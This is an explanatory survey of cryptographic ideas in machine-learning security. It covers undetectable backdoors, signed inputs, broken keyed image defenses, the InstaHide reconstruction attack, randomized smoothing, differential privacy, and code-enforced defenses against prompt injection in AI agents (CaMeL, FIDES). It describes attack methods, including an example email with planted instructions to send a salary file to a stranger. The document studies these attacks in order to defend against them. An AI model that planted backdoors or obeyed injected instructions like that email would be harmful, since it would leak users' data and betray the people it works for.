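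These theorems limit what anyone can certify about a finished model. Suppose a training method produced classifiers with no adversarial examples. If a dishonest trainer can plant an undetectable backdoor in such a classifier, the backdoored version has an adversarial example near every input, yet no efficient test can distinguish it from the robust one. Any efficient test that certifies the robust classifier would therefore also certify the backdoored one.

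The theorems don't imply that honestly trained classifiers are fragile, or show that someone could hide a backdoor in a large modern network from an inspector who has its weights. A trainer could still prove that they ran the agreed algorithm with properly random numbers, although producing the proof takes far more computation than the training itself. Other defenses against backdoors are less reliable. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that some of their backdoors survive further training. Adding random noise to each input can disable a backdoor, but only if the owner knows roughly how large the attacker's changes will be.

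### Signed inputs

In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) used computational hardness to help an honest defender. They defined robustness with a security game. A challenger trains a classifier and gives the attacker an ordinary input with its correct label. The attacker may query the classifier, and wins by returning a slightly changed input that the classifier mislabels without raising an alarm. The classifier is computationally robust if no efficient attacker wins noticeably more often than the classifier errs on ordinary inputs.

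The construction adds a digital signature to each input. Suppose an attacker can fool a photo classifier by changing 50 bits of a picture and is allowed to change up to 1,000.

1. Whoever creates an example generates a new pair of keys and signs the picture with the private key. They attach the 512-bit signature and the 256-bit public key needed to check it, and keep the private key secret.
2. They write each bit of the public key 2,001 times, a simple error-correcting code. The classifier takes a majority vote on each bit, so 1,000 changes can't alter the key it recovers.
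3. The classifier checks the signature. If the signature doesn't fit the picture, the classifier raises an alarm. Otherwise it labels the picture exactly as before.

An attacker who changes the picture needs a new matching signature, which they would have to forge without the private key. Changing only the signature achieves nothing, because the picture and its label stay the same. Replacing the public key with the attacker's own would take at least 1,001 changes. An efficient attacker can therefore hope to succeed only with pictures that the classifier already gets wrong.

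With unlimited computing power, an attacker could try every possible signature until one matched the altered picture. The attack would change 50 bits in the picture and at most 512 in the signature, which is within the limit of 1,000 changed bits. Adversarial examples therefore still exist, but finding them is as hard as breaking the signature scheme.

Garg and colleagues proved that this works for any classification task and any classifier. Their version uses shorter signatures, which exist if some one-way functions take exponential time to reverse. They also constructed a task in which the classifier has no alarm and must always give an answer. Efficient attackers almost never fool it, while attackers with unlimited computing power succeed about half the time. When examples are easy to generate, efficient attackers can do noticeably worse than unlimited ones only if some problems with quickly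 checkable answers are hard to solve in typical cases.

The photo classifier inside the wrapper is as fragile as before. Garg and colleagues anticipated the objection that their task is ad hoc, and replied that nobody had previously proved that hardness could help robustness. They left open whether hardness can help with practical tasks such as image classification. In some settings it can't. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, two of the four researchers, had already shown that when the parts of an input vary independently and the attacker is limited in how many parts it can change, an efficient attacker can find small changes that cause errors.

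### Why photographs and requests have no signer

In the constructed task, every input has a valid signature before the attacker modifies it. The light from a stop sign carries no signature, and nobody certifies a sentence as harmless before someone types it. The person who sends a harmful request usually wrote all of it, so there is no original to protect from tampering and no limit on how much they may change. In Garg's construction, such a person could generate a pair of keys and sign the request themselves.

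A practical system therefore needs signatures from keys it already trusts. A provenance signature shows which device, person or organization signed a file and that nobody has changed the file since. Some cameras can already sign photographs as they take them. If software accepts only pictures signed by one security camera, an attacker who alters even a single pixel in transit has to forge a signature. The signature check rules out every attack that alters pictures in transit, including ones nobody has invented yet, regardless of how good the classifier is.

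The signature protects a picture only after the camera signs it. An attacker can put stickers on the stop sign or hold a printed picture in front of the lens, and the camera will sign what it records. Cropping or compressing a photograph invalidates the signature even though the picture still shows the same thing, so somebody has to vouch for every edit. An attacker who extracts the key from a camera can sign anything. Most pictures have no signature, so a general-purpose classifier that refused unsigned ones would be nearly useless.

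Signatures on text have similar limits. Many mail servers sign outgoing email, which makes it harder for a stranger to send mail in a bank's name. Spammers responded by registering their own domains and signing their spam. A signature on a prompt could help an operator trace abuse to a customer, or help a program tell a user's instructions from text on a web page. It couldn't show whether the request was harmful, since a nurse and a poisoner could both validly sign the same question about overdoses.

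### Detecting an attack or answering correctly anyway

Garg's classifier gives no answer when it detects tampering. A defender might instead try to give the right answer without knowing whether anyone has tampered with the input. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, call these approaches defense by detection and defense by mitigation. They define both through a three-message exchange in which the defender publishes a trained model, the attacker sends inputs, and the defender responds.

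Both definitions require the model to be accurate on ordinary inputs and the defender to rarely flag those inputs as suspicious. Detection succeeds if, whatever inputs an efficient attacker sends, the published model answers correctly or the defender flags them. In mitigation, the defender may replace the model's answers, and succeeds if the new answers are correct or it flags the inputs. The attacker and the responding defender both get far fewer samples of the task than the defender used for training.

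For classification, Gluch and Goldwasser proved that a detector exists exactly when a mitigator does. A detector is also a mitigator, since the defender can keep the model's answers and flag whatever the detector flags. To turn a mitigator into a detector, the defender compares the mitigator's answers with the published model's and raises the flag if they differ much. This works because each input has only one correct label. In generative tasks, a disagreement doesn't reveal an error, because two good essays on the same question can differ in every sentence.

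They then constructed a generative task where mitigation works but no efficient detector can succeed. Training uses K samples and mitigation needs only about √K more, while detection fails even with many more than K. The proof assumes secure versions of three tools: encryption that allows computing on encrypted data, short proofs that reveal nothing except that a claim is true, and signatures that nobody can forge.

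The idea is easiest to follow in a 2026 revision of the paper, retitled *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, which measures computing time instead of samples. Each question contains the state of a very long calculation after some number of steps, ℓ. A valid answer is a state at least √ℓ steps further on, so every answer is also a harder question. An attacker can feed a model's answers back to it as new questions and reach step one million in at most about 2,000 rounds. Eventually the questions go beyond anything the model could have computed during training, and it gives a wrong answer.

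Half of the ordinary questions are encrypted, so the attacker can encrypt the fatal question too, and no detector can tell how far along the calculation is. But a defender who starts computing after the question arrives only has to continue the calculation for about a thousand more steps, which doesn't require decrypting the question. The defender then answers correctly without learning whether the question came from an attacker.

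Detection also has theoretical limits for language models. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves under cryptographic assumptions that no efficient filter outside the model can make certain specially constructed models safe.

Mitigation can also deal with backdoors that nobody can detect. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2025) remove them using only a model's answers. Their methods require the correct answers to follow a simple mathematical rule. If the rule is a linear function f, for example, then f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for every r. An owner who distrusts the model's answer on x can choose r at random, ask about x + r and r, and subtract. Each question looks random on its own, so the attacker can't aim either at the backdoor. The methods extend to low-degree polynomials, but nobody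 knows a comparable rule for photographs.

Experiments with extra computation at answer time have given mixed results. In 2022, Francesco Croce and colleagues tested image defenses that use it against adaptive attacks. None improved on the fixed models underneath, and all needed more computation. Wojciech Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that language models resist many attacks better when they reason for longer, with exceptions such as attacks that make the model reason less. The theorem doesn't predict either result, because its defender carries out a separate, exactly specified calculation and never uses the trained model.

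### Attack or defense?

*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that every learning task allows at least one of three things: a watermark that identifies a model, a defense against adversarial inputs, or a transferable attack. A transferable attack produces inputs that look ordinary and fool every efficient defender. The 2026 revision of Gluch and Goldwasser's paper proves that for classification, either a defense or a transferable attack must exist, provided that one side has about the square of the other's computing resources, such as 2^60 operations against 2^30.

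The proof treats the contest as a game in which attackers and defenders choose among all programs of limited size. If the attackers have the better strategy, combining a few of their programs gives an attack that works against every defender, and if the defenders do, combining a few of theirs gives a defense. The proof shows only that a winning combination exists, not which side wins for photographs. The attacker may also submit any input, so the result doesn't directly apply to small changes to a given picture.

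The revision also shows how to make any task impossible to defend. Every input gets a public key and one encrypted bit. The bit is 0 in ordinary inputs, and changing it to 1 flips the correct label. An attacker replaces it with an encrypted random bit. If public-key encryption is secure, no efficient defender without the private key can tell this input from an ordinary one or do better than guess its label. The attachment doesn't change how hard the picture itself is to recognize, yet it can make an easy task hopeless for the defender, just as Garg's signature can make a fragile classifier robust without changing the picture.

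## Adding secret keys, encodings and certificates to learned models

Since 2018, several teams have tried giving classifier owners a secret key, on the theory that classifiers are weak because their owners have no secret. Attackers got around the best-known schemes within a few years. Another team tried to hide training images with an encoding that resembled encryption, but the encoding failed within months. Randomized smoothing and differential privacy have lasted. Both add random noise and come with a proof of exactly what the noise achieves.

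### Scrambling images with a key

In *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018) proposed using a secret key to rearrange the pixels of every image before it reaches the classifier, with the same arrangement for training images and new ones. Following Kerckhoffs's principle, they assumed that the attacker knows the design and the training data and can observe the classifier's output, but doesn't have the key. Without the key, the attacker can't calculate how a pixel affects the error.

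Each handwritten digit in the test has 784 pixels, which can be arranged in 784!, or about 2^6413, ways. Under gradient attacks, an undefended classifier had an error rate of 92% to 100%, while the keyed classifier had an error rate of 9% to 18%. The paper left attacks that don't use gradients to future work.

Rearranging a whole image destroys the local patterns that image classifiers rely on. On the small color photographs of CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy from 95% to 65% even without an attacker. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (AprilPyone and Kiya, 2020) therefore scrambles images only within small blocks. The usual version cuts an image into 4 × 4-pixel squares, each with 48 color values, and rearranges the values in every square in the same secret order. A second version inverts the brightness of a secret half of the values, and a third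 replaces that half using an encrypted lookup table. The third version classified 92.30% of ordinary images correctly and 91.48% under a gradient attack within the usual ε limit, far better than the best model on RobustBench.

The result depended on what the attacker could see. AprilPyone and Kiya assumed that the attacker never gets the classifier's answer to an image scrambled with the right key. That assumption rules out the chosen queries that a cipher has to withstand. It's also unrealistic for an online service that scrambles incoming images itself, because anyone who sends the service an image gets such an answer.

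A month later, AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Ensemble of Models Trained by Key-based Transformed Images for Adversarially Robust Defense*, let the attacker see those answers. Two attacks that need only the classifier's output now fooled the block-shuffling version on more than 99% of images, up from 3% and 0.2%, and did about as well against Taran's scheme. The attacker didn't need the key because the service applied it for them.

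AprilPyone and Kiya then proposed having nine classifiers with different keys vote on the answer, which reduced the attack success rate to below 9% of images. But the attacker saw scores from only one classifier, which the other eight could outvote, so the attacks may have failed simply because they targeted that classifier instead of the combined vote.

### Getting around the key

These schemes are much weaker than their number of keys suggests. There are 48!, or about 2^203, ways to rearrange a block, far more than the number of AES-128 keys. But, as with a simple substitution cipher, an attacker can use a partly correct key.

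AprilPyone and Kiya showed this with the brightness-inverting version, which has about 2^45 keys. Their attacker has a copy of the weights and starts with a random key. The attacker swaps two of the key's entries, keeps the swap if the classifier then gets more of 128 test images right, and repeats. After at most 11,280 trial swaps, the key was close enough to the real one for the attacker to fool the classifier on 78% of images, compared with under 4% for keys found by random search. The same search failed against the other two versions.

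Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022), in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, found an attack on block shuffling that doesn't look for the key at all. It also requires the classifier's weights:

1. Replace the secret scrambling step with a small trainable network.
2. Keep the classifier's weights fixed, and train the small network on ordinary labeled images until the classifier labels them correctly.
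3. Run an ordinary gradient attack on the combination, and submit the resulting images to the real system.

This attack reduced the accuracy of block shuffling from 97% to zero. The attacker only needs to find some way of feeding images to the classifier that makes it work, which need not be the owner's arrangement. Block shuffling is an easy target because a single network layer can represent it exactly.

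Rusu and colleagues also designed a more complicated scheme, in which a 64-bit key determines how a small network encodes each image. When they tried 100,000 wrong keys, the classifier still labeled about 30% of images correctly on average, three times the rate expected from guessing. With their replacement network, trained without the key, the classifier labeled 95.35% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 93.08% for the owner using the key. The attack reduced the scheme's accuracy to about 35%, lower than that of a 2018 model with adversarial training. Rusu and colleagues had not claimed that the scheme was robust.

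An image scrambled with a secret key must keep the patterns that distinguish cats from trucks, or a classifier can't learn from it, and attackers can learn from the same patterns. Proper AES encryption would hide those patterns, but changing one pixel would turn that part of the image into unrelated noise, and no classifier could learn from the result. Hiding more of the image also lowers accuracy. In AprilPyone and Kiya's tests, shuffling within 2 × 2 pixel blocks gave 94.45% accuracy on ordinary images, but 16 × 16 blocks gave only 76.22%.

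Methods that scramble images for privacy have the same problem. *Visual Security Evaluation of Learnable Image Encryption Methods against Ciphertext-only Attacks* (Sirichotedumrong and Kiya, 2020) tested methods that hide a picture from people but let a network learn from it. An attack based on an image generator could reconstruct visual information from most of them. *Generative Model-Based Attack on Learnable Image Encryption for Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning* (2023) reports a better attack.

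Researchers still propose keyed defenses. *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted models for Enhancing Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2024) builds on block shuffling, and *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) describes a detector whose only secret is a fixed string of bits. The latter paper also considers an attacker who knows everything except the string and averages over its plausible values.

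### InstaHide

Yangsibo Huang, Zhao Song, Kai Li and Sanjeev Arora designed InstaHide in 2020 to protect training data. A hospital could use it to send encoded scans to an outside company, which would train a model without seeing any patient's scan. The designers described the encoding as encrypting each image with a one-time secret key. InstaHide won second place in that year's Bell Labs Prize.

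The strongest version works like this:

1. Take two private images and four public ones, such as pictures from the internet.
2. Blend all six using random weights that add up to 1.
3. Flip the sign of each value in the blended image at random.

The owner also blends the labels of the two private images and repeats the process with new choices for each pass through the training data.

The last step resembles a one-time pad in using a fresh random bit for every value, but the bit hides only the sign. If a blended value is 0.3, the encoding contains either 0.3 or −0.3, so anyone can recover the magnitude by ignoring the sign.

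InstaHide's designers published a challenge consisting of 5,000 encodings made from 100 private images. Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, solved it in three stages:

1. They took the absolute value of every number, which undid the sign flips.
2. They trained a neural network to recognize when two encodings shared a private image. It was right 91% of the time. Comparing every pair of encodings took 10 minutes and let them sort the encodings into 100 overlapping groups, one for each private image.
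3. They used gradient descent to find the private images that best explained all the encodings. Each private image appeared in about 100 encodings, blended with different images each time, which gave them plenty of information.

The attack recovered all 100 images, and the results looked almost identical to the originals. Mixing more images into each encoding made the attack stronger. If the attacker also had the public images, a single encoding was usually enough.

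InstaHide's designers hadn't proved that it met a precise definition of privacy. Carlini and colleagues proved that no useful encoding can meet the kind of definition cryptographers use. Suppose an attacker names two datasets that differ in one example, and has to tell which one the owner encoded. If models trained on the encoded data reach even 51% accuracy on a few different tasks, some attacker has an advantage of roughly 1/(3n), where n is the number of examples. With 50,000 examples, that is only about one in 150,000, but it doesn't count as negligible because it shrinks too slowly, in proportion to 1/n.

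In another of their theorems, the attacker has a much larger advantage when the encoding processes images and labels separately. If a learner can use the encodings to answer many unrelated questions about an image, the combined answers can tell one image from another. Neither theorem rules out an encoding that only prevents attackers from reconstructing the images, which InstaHide failed to do.

### Randomized smoothing

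Mathias Lécuyer and colleagues showed how to use noise to produce certificates for large networks, which are proofs of robustness to a stated set of changes. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues improved the method, called randomized smoothing, in 2019. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) explains that it turns any classifier f into a smoothed classifier g. The owner makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and runs f on all of them. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f gives most often. The noise added to each color value is independent and follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

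Let pA be the probability that f gives the most common label to a noisy copy, and pB the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed answer can't change if the attacker moves the image by a distance less than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point that has a fraction p of the area under a standard bell curve to its left. If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(pA) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(pB) is −1.28, so R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

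Moving the image by a distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. If d is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the share of copies with each label can't change much. Among all classifiers with the same starting shares, the worst case is a flat boundary between the winning label and the rest, with the attacker moving the image straight toward it. The winner's share then falls from 90% to Φ(1.28 − d/σ), where Φ(x) is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of x, and the runner-up's share rises from 10% to Φ(−1.28 + d/σ). Both shares are 50% when d reaches 0.64, which is 1.28σ.

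This guarantee needs no hardness assumption and holds even against an attacker with unlimited computing power and a full copy of f. Measured robustness should therefore never fall below certified robustness. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) found measured robustness above certified accuracy in every comparison, by up to 30 percentage points, although it tested only attacks built against a different model.

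#### What a certificate leaves out

The guarantee covers only the stated set of changes. If color values run from 0 to 1, a distance of 0.64 corresponds to changing every value in a CIFAR-10 photograph by about 3 steps out of 255. The attacker in RobustBench's main test can change each value by 8 steps, a distance of 1.74. To cover that distance with σ = 0.5, f would have to give the same label to about 99.97% of the noisy copies. Increasing σ lowers that percentage, but it also makes the pictures harder to recognize.

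*Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) lists extensions of smoothing to rotations, shifts, changes to a few pixels and tampered training data. Each extension needs an exact description of the allowed changes, and nobody has one for all the ways to reword a harmful request. A certificate also doesn't show that the answer is correct. If g labels a cat as a dog, the owner may be able to certify that the label will stay the same under the allowed changes. *Position* (2025), which also gives the formula for R, argues that certified robustness does not yet amount to model security.

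Certificates also take a lot of computation. Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a large network, so the owner has to estimate it from samples and use a cautious lower limit. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the owner can be 99.9% confident that pA is at least 99.3%, which gives a radius of about 1.23 when σ is 0.5. If 100,000 copies all get the same label, the radius is only 1.91, which is 55% larger for 100 times the work. Lengthening a cipher's key adds far more security for the extra work. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) describes provable defenses as often impractical because they need so much computation.

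Even so, certified accuracy has improved. In his 2022 talk, Carlini contrasted six years of training robust networks with using a single diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise. His team used one to clean up the noisy copies before classifying them, and certified 71% accuracy on ImageNet for distances up to 0.5. A change of that size, spread evenly over the image, moves each color value by about a third of a step.

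*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reported 86.1% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a distance of 0.5 and 81.0% at 3.0. The best earlier method in its comparison reached 69.8% and 29.2%. Distance here is the sum of the changes to an image's color values, so a limit of 3.0 lets the attacker switch only three of the 3,072 values from zero to maximum. The method also treats the network as a linear function near each image, which is only approximately true, so its figures are only as reliable as that approximation unless someone proves a limit on the error.

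### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is the strongest example of a lasting guarantee in machine-learning security. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006. It limits what anyone can learn about a single record from the result of a computation, such as a published statistic or a trained model.

In its usual form, the definition compares any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record. An algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

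Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

A small ε means that adding or removing one record barely changes the probability of any result. The δ allows for a tiny chance of a larger difference.

A survey method from 1965 satisfies this definition. Each person asked a sensitive yes-or-no question secretly flips a coin. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully. If it lands tails, they flip again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone whose true answer is yes says "yes" three quarters of the time, and someone whose true answer is no says it one quarter of the time. The probabilities differ by a factor of at most 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1, and δ is zero. A single answer proves nothing about the person who gave it, but the totals can be used to estimate the true share. If 40% of people say "yes", the true share is about 2 × (0.40 − 0.25), or 30%.

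#### What ε means

A security game makes ε easier to interpret. A challenger flips a coin to decide whether to include one person's record, then runs the algorithm. The attacker knows every other record, sees the output and guesses whether that record was included. If δ is zero, the attacker is right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε). This bound is 52.5% when ε is 0.1, 73% when ε is 1 and 99.97% when ε is 8.

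Cryptographers would want this probability to be almost exactly 50%, but then the algorithm couldn't learn anything. Replacing all n records one at a time changes the probability of a result by a factor of at most e^(nε), again with δ at zero. If ε is much smaller than 1/n, that factor is close to 1, and any given result has nearly the same probability for every dataset. Differential privacy therefore allows some leakage and measures it.

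The leakage also adds up predictably, a property called composition. If two computations on the same data have budgets ε₁ and ε₂, the combined budget for an attacker who sees both results is at most ε₁ + ε₂. A hundred computations at ε = 0.1 have a total budget of 10, or about 5.9 under a tighter rule that allows a δ of 10⁻⁵. Developers who stack prompt filters have no comparable rule for calculating how secure the combination is.

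Further processing of a private result can't weaken the guarantee. The bound holds even if an attacker uses other databases or methods that nobody has invented yet. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) notes that every later use of a privately trained model therefore has the same protection as its weights.

#### Training a private model

The standard way to train such a model adds two operations to each training step. The developer calculates a separate gradient for every training example and shortens any that exceed a fixed maximum length, which limits each example's influence. They then add random noise in proportion to that maximum before updating the weights. *LLM-CEG* (2026) describes the accountant, a tool that adds up the privacy loss over all the steps.

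Both operations make learning harder. According to *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025), the best ordinary models classify about 90% of ImageNet photographs correctly, while a fully private method with ε = 8 reached 39.2%. ε = 8 is also a weak guarantee in the worst case, because the bound allows an attacker to be right almost every time. Actual attacks may be much less accurate, but the proof doesn't guarantee that.

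How much privacy hinders learning depends on the task. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Price of Privacy for Language Identification and Generation*, proved that privacy need not lower the rate of learning in the idealized problem of identifying a language from examples. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* points out that private training of real language models takes much more memory and time because it calculates a separate gradient for every example. It also argues that private training often protects against the wrong attacker, because it assumes the attacker has the model's weights, while most users see only its output.

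The privacy guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. If each email is one record and a phone number appears in ten emails, the privacy budget for the phone number is ten times as large. With ε = 8 per email, the phone number's ε is 80, which guarantees practically no privacy.

#### Why it has lasted

Differential privacy has an exact definition that doesn't depend on what the data mean. The definition applies to every record and every possible result, so nobody has to decide whether a record is sensitive or a model's answer is harmful. Designers can therefore prove that an algorithm satisfies the definition before anyone attacks.

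The other reason is the secret randomness. A scrambling key stays the same for the life of the classifier, so an attacker can keep gathering information about it. Private training uses fresh noise at each step and throws it away. InstaHide also used fresh randomness, but it had no proof that this hid the images, and an attacker could remove the sign flips by taking absolute values. In differential privacy, the amount of noise is calculated from how much one record can change the result.

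Implementations can still fail. In 2012 Ilya Mironov showed that rounding errors in ordinary computer arithmetic could reveal the data that the noise was meant to hide. Programs also usually generate the noise with a pseudorandom generator, so in practice the guarantee depends on the generator's security. Neither problem affects the theorem, and developers can fix both without a new definition.

Randomized smoothing grew out of the same mathematics. Lécuyer and colleagues obtained their certificates by treating the values in an image like the records in a database. In both cases, the defender adds enough noise to hide a small change while preserving the overall pattern. This doesn't work for a prompt filter whose attacker can rewrite the whole request, because enough noise to hide such a large change would also hide the request's meaning.

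## Enforcing an AI agent's permissions outside the model

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are functions that perform actions such as sending email, reading files and moving money. Prompt injection does most of its damage through these tools, and adaptive attackers have got past most of the trained models meant to detect it. Ordinary code can limit what any text causes the agent to do without judging whether the text is hostile, just as AES can encrypt text without understanding it.

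*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports a small test that used planted text to try to make an agent email secret data to an attacker. A prompt warning the agent not to leak data failed in all five trials, while each of two rules enforced in code stopped the leak in all five of its trials.

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues state the principle behind such rules. Once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so designers have to give up some flexibility.

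### CaMeL, step by step

Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, proposed in 2023 that an assistant should use two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text, but has no tools. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) developed this idea into a system called CaMeL. The following example of how it works is similar to the one in Willison's *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025).

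Suppose a user tells an assistant to check an email thread and send Bob the report he requested there, using the new address he gave. An attacker has added a message to the thread, telling the assistant to send the salary file to a stranger.

1. The privileged model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python:

```
thread  = get_thread("Bob")
title   = ask_reader("Which report does Bob want?", thread)
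address = ask_reader("What is Bob's new address?", thread)
send_email(to=address, attachment=find_file(title))
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the thread and labels it with its source and the people allowed to read it.
3. The quarantined model reads the thread and returns a title and an address. The interpreter stores both in variables that inherit the thread's labels. The privileged model never sees what they contain.
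4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy, a small function that examines the call and its labels and either allows or denies it. Here, the recipient's address must come from a trusted source or have the user's approval, and the recipient must be allowed to read the attachment.

Even if the quarantined model follows the attacker's message completely, it can't send anything or add a line to the program. It can still return the stranger's address instead of Bob's. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out that Willison's original design would then have sent the report to the stranger. In CaMeL, the label shows that the address came from the thread, so the interpreter asks the user before sending. If the model returns the title of the salary file, the interpreter blocks the email because Bob may not read that file. If the model returns the title of another report that Bob may read,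 no rule applies, and Bob gets the wrong report.

Bob's real address comes from the same thread, so the interpreter has to ask the user about it too. It treats both addresses the same way, so the user has to spot the stranger's.

A policy check returns the same result for the same call every time, whereas an attacker can eventually get past a filter by trying repeatedly.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the whole program before any of it runs. One of its rules forbids disconnecting a computer from a company's network without approval from the security team. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when it reached the disconnection step, perhaps after a long and expensive analysis. CaMeLoT checks every path through the program first and sends any path that breaks a rule back to the privileged model, which can repair the plan. It treats a loop as if it could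 run any number of times, so it may reject some safe programs.

### Simpler designs

CaMeL is an example of one of the six patterns that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe. The others restrict agents in simpler ways.

| Pattern | How it limits the agent | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Nothing, if it appears only in the results |
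| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading untrusted data | Rewrite the body of a planned email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without dangerous tools reads each document and returns, for example, yes or no | Get its own document wrongly included |
| Dual LLM | One model plans, and another reads without tools | Change a value, such as an address |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Rewrite the body of a planned email |
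| Context minimization | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the action chosen before the deletion |

The best design pattern depends on the agent's job. An agent that collects invoices and emails them to the accounting department can use the map-reduce pattern. One model looks at each file and answers only whether it is an invoice, so a malicious file can at worst be mistaken for one, which an attacker could also achieve by sending a fake invoice.

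### Information-flow control

Information-flow control labels data and restricts where it may go. Computer scientists have studied it since the 1970s. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that applies it to agents. One label records who could have written a piece of data, and another records who may read it. When the agent combines two documents, the labels on the result list every possible writer of either document, but only the readers allowed to see both. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document and Ben, Cara and Dev may read the other, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both.

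FIDES enforces two main rules. The agent may take an important action only if untrusted data did not influence the decision, and it may send information only to people allowed to read it. Designers can relax the first rule for part of an action, for instance by letting untrusted text determine the body of a message but not its recipient.

CaMeL writes its whole program before reading anything, while FIDES plans one step at a time, which helps when the next step depends on the content of a text. After each tool call, FIDES shows the planning model the trusted results and hides untrusted ones in variables. If a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar, the planning model has to learn whether there is a request. FIDES can have a quarantined model read the emails and answer only yes or no. An attacker who controls the emails then controls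 one bit of the plan, so they may cause a false calendar entry but can't give the planning model a new instruction.

### The cost in tasks and computation

*AgentDojo* is a test environment with 97 ordinary tasks, such as managing email and using online banking, and 629 security tests. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on the banking tasks. With its policies on, CaMeL stopped every attack in the runs that finished but completed only 37.5% of ordinary tasks, about half as many as with the policies off. In 97 of the 144 pairings of a banking task with an attack, the attack needs a tool call or file that the plan would never include, so fixing the plan in advance is generally enough. The policies matter mainly in the other 47. Even there, in tests with one model, CaMeL resisted 138 of 141 attacks with the policies off, so the policies seemed to add little protection.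 But these were the benchmark's standard attacks, and the policies might matter more against an attacker who knew the plan and could concentrate on the cases where fixing it isn't enough.

Costa and colleagues measured how FIDES affects task completion with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The table gives the share of ordinary tasks completed when nobody was attacking. The last column is the share of tasks whose sequence of actions depends on data the agent has to read.

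| Tasks | Undefended agent | Same agent with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks | Plan depends on data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks against the undefended agent and 21 against FIDES without its policy checks. With the checks on, no attack succeeded against any agent they used. Some of the lost usefulness comes from the model's mistakes with hidden variables, and a stronger model makes fewer of them. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Better models can't recover all the lost usefulness, because some banking tasks tell the agent to act on the contents of an untrusted file, which the policies forbid.

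These designs also use more tokens, the units of text that a model processes and its provider charges for. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes versions of CaMeL and FIDES for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. The FIDES version used 29.6 times as many because it sends the full history to the planning model at every step.

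### An exact definition of a secure agent

In the chosen-plaintext game, the attacker should learn practically nothing. An agent can't meet that standard, because a useful agent reveals some of its user's data on purpose. A calendar assistant, for example, may share its user's free times with anyone who requests a meeting.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) compares an agent with an imaginary reference agent that follows the same plan under the same restrictions but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is secure if it lets an attacker tell two values of the user's data apart only when the reference agent would too. For example, suppose an assistant answers meeting requests by sending the user's calendar. An injection that makes it send the calendar does no harm by this definition, because the attacker could have obtained the calendar by requesting a meeting.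 An injection that makes it add a password-reset code is a leak, because no meeting request would make the reference agent send the code.

Dongol proved that a simple restriction makes every plan secure in this sense. When the agent first reads untrusted text, the enforcing code must permanently withdraw every tool that an injection could call. The proof, which a computer has checked, doesn't assume that the model resists any attack, but it does assume that each injection causes a single tool call, that the secret data doesn't affect when the model obeys, and that the attacker sees the agent's messages but not their timing. Withdrawing the tools later isn't enough. If an agent reads an email, then a secret, and only then loses its ability to send messages, text planted in the email can make it send the secret before it loses that ability.

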